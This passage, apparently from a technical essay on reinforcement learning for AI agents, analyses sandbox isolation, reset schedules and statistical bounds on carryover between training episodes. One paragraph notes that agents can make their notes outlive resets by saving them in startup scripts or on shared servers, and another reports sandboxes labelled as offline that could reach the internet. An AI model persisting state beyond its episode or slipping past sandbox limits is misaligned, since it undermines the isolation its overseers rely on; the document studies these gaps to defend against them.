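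The main expense of separate environments is running more of them at once. Each sandbox in Amazon's standard setup reserves two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, so a group of eight reserves 16 cores and 64 gigabytes. Yan and colleagues sampled sandboxes and found that they used only 10.5% of their reserved processor time and 1.9% of their reserved memory. They estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors in the same runs, so separate environments are affordable for coding agents.

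A rule against sharing grading sandboxes within a group would also probably prevent many of the quickest opportunities for reuse. In one set of Amazon runs, about 80% of requests for the same image came within ten seconds of each other, and many of these probably came from the same group.

For websites, *CUA-Sandbox* separates the data without duplicating the software. Making a full private copy of a 3.6-gigabyte shop database took 5.5 seconds and 3.67 gigabytes of storage, while storing only each environment's changes took 0.07 seconds and 0.11 megabytes. Handling state outside the database added 0.8 seconds to preparation and 1.1 seconds to each reset.

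Using *CUA-Sandbox* instead of ordinary Docker environments did not visibly affect learning. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's success rate on three benchmarks by 3.0, 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points with *CUA-Sandbox*, and by 3.1, 3.2 and 3.9 with Docker. Each arrangement had only one training run, so the comparison could easily miss a small difference.

Separate environments also make experiments more informative. Jia, Kallus and Yu (2023), in *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference*, study units that affect both one another and later periods. They group interacting units into clusters and randomize treatment independently for each cluster in each block of time. Their bound on squared error is no better for 64 sandboxes on one server than for a single sandbox. Splitting the 64 evenly among eight servers that don't interact cuts the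 bound by a factor of eight, and isolating every sandbox cuts it by a factor of 64.

*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) gains further precision by balancing the schedule so that a fixed share of units receives the treatment at every step and every unit receives it equally often. The results assume that units do not affect one another, so the method suits separate sandboxes but not those that write to a shared server.

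### Where the bounds fail

Irreversible changes violate the assumption that carryover decays, and Hu and Wager exclude effects that persist or accumulate. If each episode has a 1% chance of making a permanent change, the distance between used and clean starting states reaches 0.63 after 100 episodes, and the bound is then almost uninformative. Inside a sandbox, hard resets can undo these changes, and one after every eight episodes keeps the distance from exceeding 0.07. Where no reset can undo the change, the team can only make it less likely, for example by blocking the action that causes it.

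Rebuilding the sandbox does not remove the error that comes from external accounts. Suppose leftovers inside the sandbox contribute a distance of 0.02 and the state of a signed-in account contributes another 0.05. The total is then at most 0.07, and rebuilding the sandbox after every episode lowers this bound only to 0.05. The account's contribution is also harder to measure. An account that has placed hundreds of orders has no clean version to compare it with, and a new account may differ from it for other reasons, such as stricter limits on new customers.

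Agents can also change the rate of decay. The calculation with 0.10 and 0.05 assumes that survival depends only on the reset, but an agent can make its notes last longer by saving them in a startup script or on a shared server. It may do this without intending to help later episodes. The leftovers that accumulate are therefore the ones the reset is worst at removing. After ten resets, 60% of leftovers with a 95% chance of surviving each reset are still there, compared with only 0.1% of those with a 50% chance.

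Measuring decay over a single reset can lead a team to underestimate the total loss from carryover. Suppose that of an initial loss of 0.10, 0.09 comes from leftovers that halve at each reset and 0.01 from leftovers that shrink by only 5%. After one reset, 54.5% of the loss remains. If the team assumes this rate will continue, it will predict a total loss of 0.22 across all episodes. The true total is 0.38, and more than half of it comes from the leftovers that shrink slowly.

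A cap on reuse is much less sensitive to this mistake. With a hard reset every four episodes, the predicted and true totals for the first episode are 0.184 and 0.186. Even if the effect never fades, the three successors can lose at most 0.30 in total, provided that none loses more than the first of them. The cap therefore gives a more trustworthy bound than an estimated rate of decay, but only for state that the hard reset destroys.

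### Measurements that would support a bound

Inspecting sandboxes cannot by itself set an upper limit on the distance between used and new ones. If a check flags 2% of used sandboxes and no new ones, the distance is at least 0.02, but it could be much larger because the check can miss other differences. An upper limit on the effect has to come from comparing rewards. If a frozen model ran 4,400 episodes after hard resets and 4,400 after ordinary ones, with pass rates near 50% and no observed difference, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±2.1 percentage points.

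Such an average can hide effects that cancel. Leftovers that raise the pass rate by ten points on half the tasks and lower it by ten on the rest don't change the average, but they distort the updates for every task. The team could check for this by computing the average update from used sandboxes and from two separate sets of new ones, all with the same frozen model. If the update from the used sandboxes differs from the two new-sandbox updates by more than those two differ from each other, leftovers are changing what the model learns.

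Decay has to be measured over several resets, and the number of episodes required rises quickly as the loss shrinks. Detecting the initial loss of 0.10 takes about 390 episodes per arm. Three episodes later, the loss is 0.0125, and detecting it takes about 25,000 per arm. Few teams will run enough episodes to measure these later losses well, which is another reason to rely on a cap.

For state outside the sandbox, the most useful evidence is a test of what agents can reach. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labeled as blocking outgoing traffic, and all six could connect to the internet because the software that created them had never installed the blocking rule. Their system now applies the label only if it installs the rule, and it tests the connection from inside the sandbox before grading.

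Any bound also goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose an update changes the distribution of what an episode leaves behind by a distance of at most α, and each episode and its reset leave a fraction c of any existing difference. In the long run, the distribution of starting states then moves by at most α/(1 − c). *FERPO* uses the same two-step argument for policy updates, in which existing differences shrink while the new policy adds more. If α is 0.01, starting states move by at most 0.02 when half of any difference survives, but by up to 0.2 when 95% does. A team therefore has to repeat its measurements more often when leftovers fade slowly.
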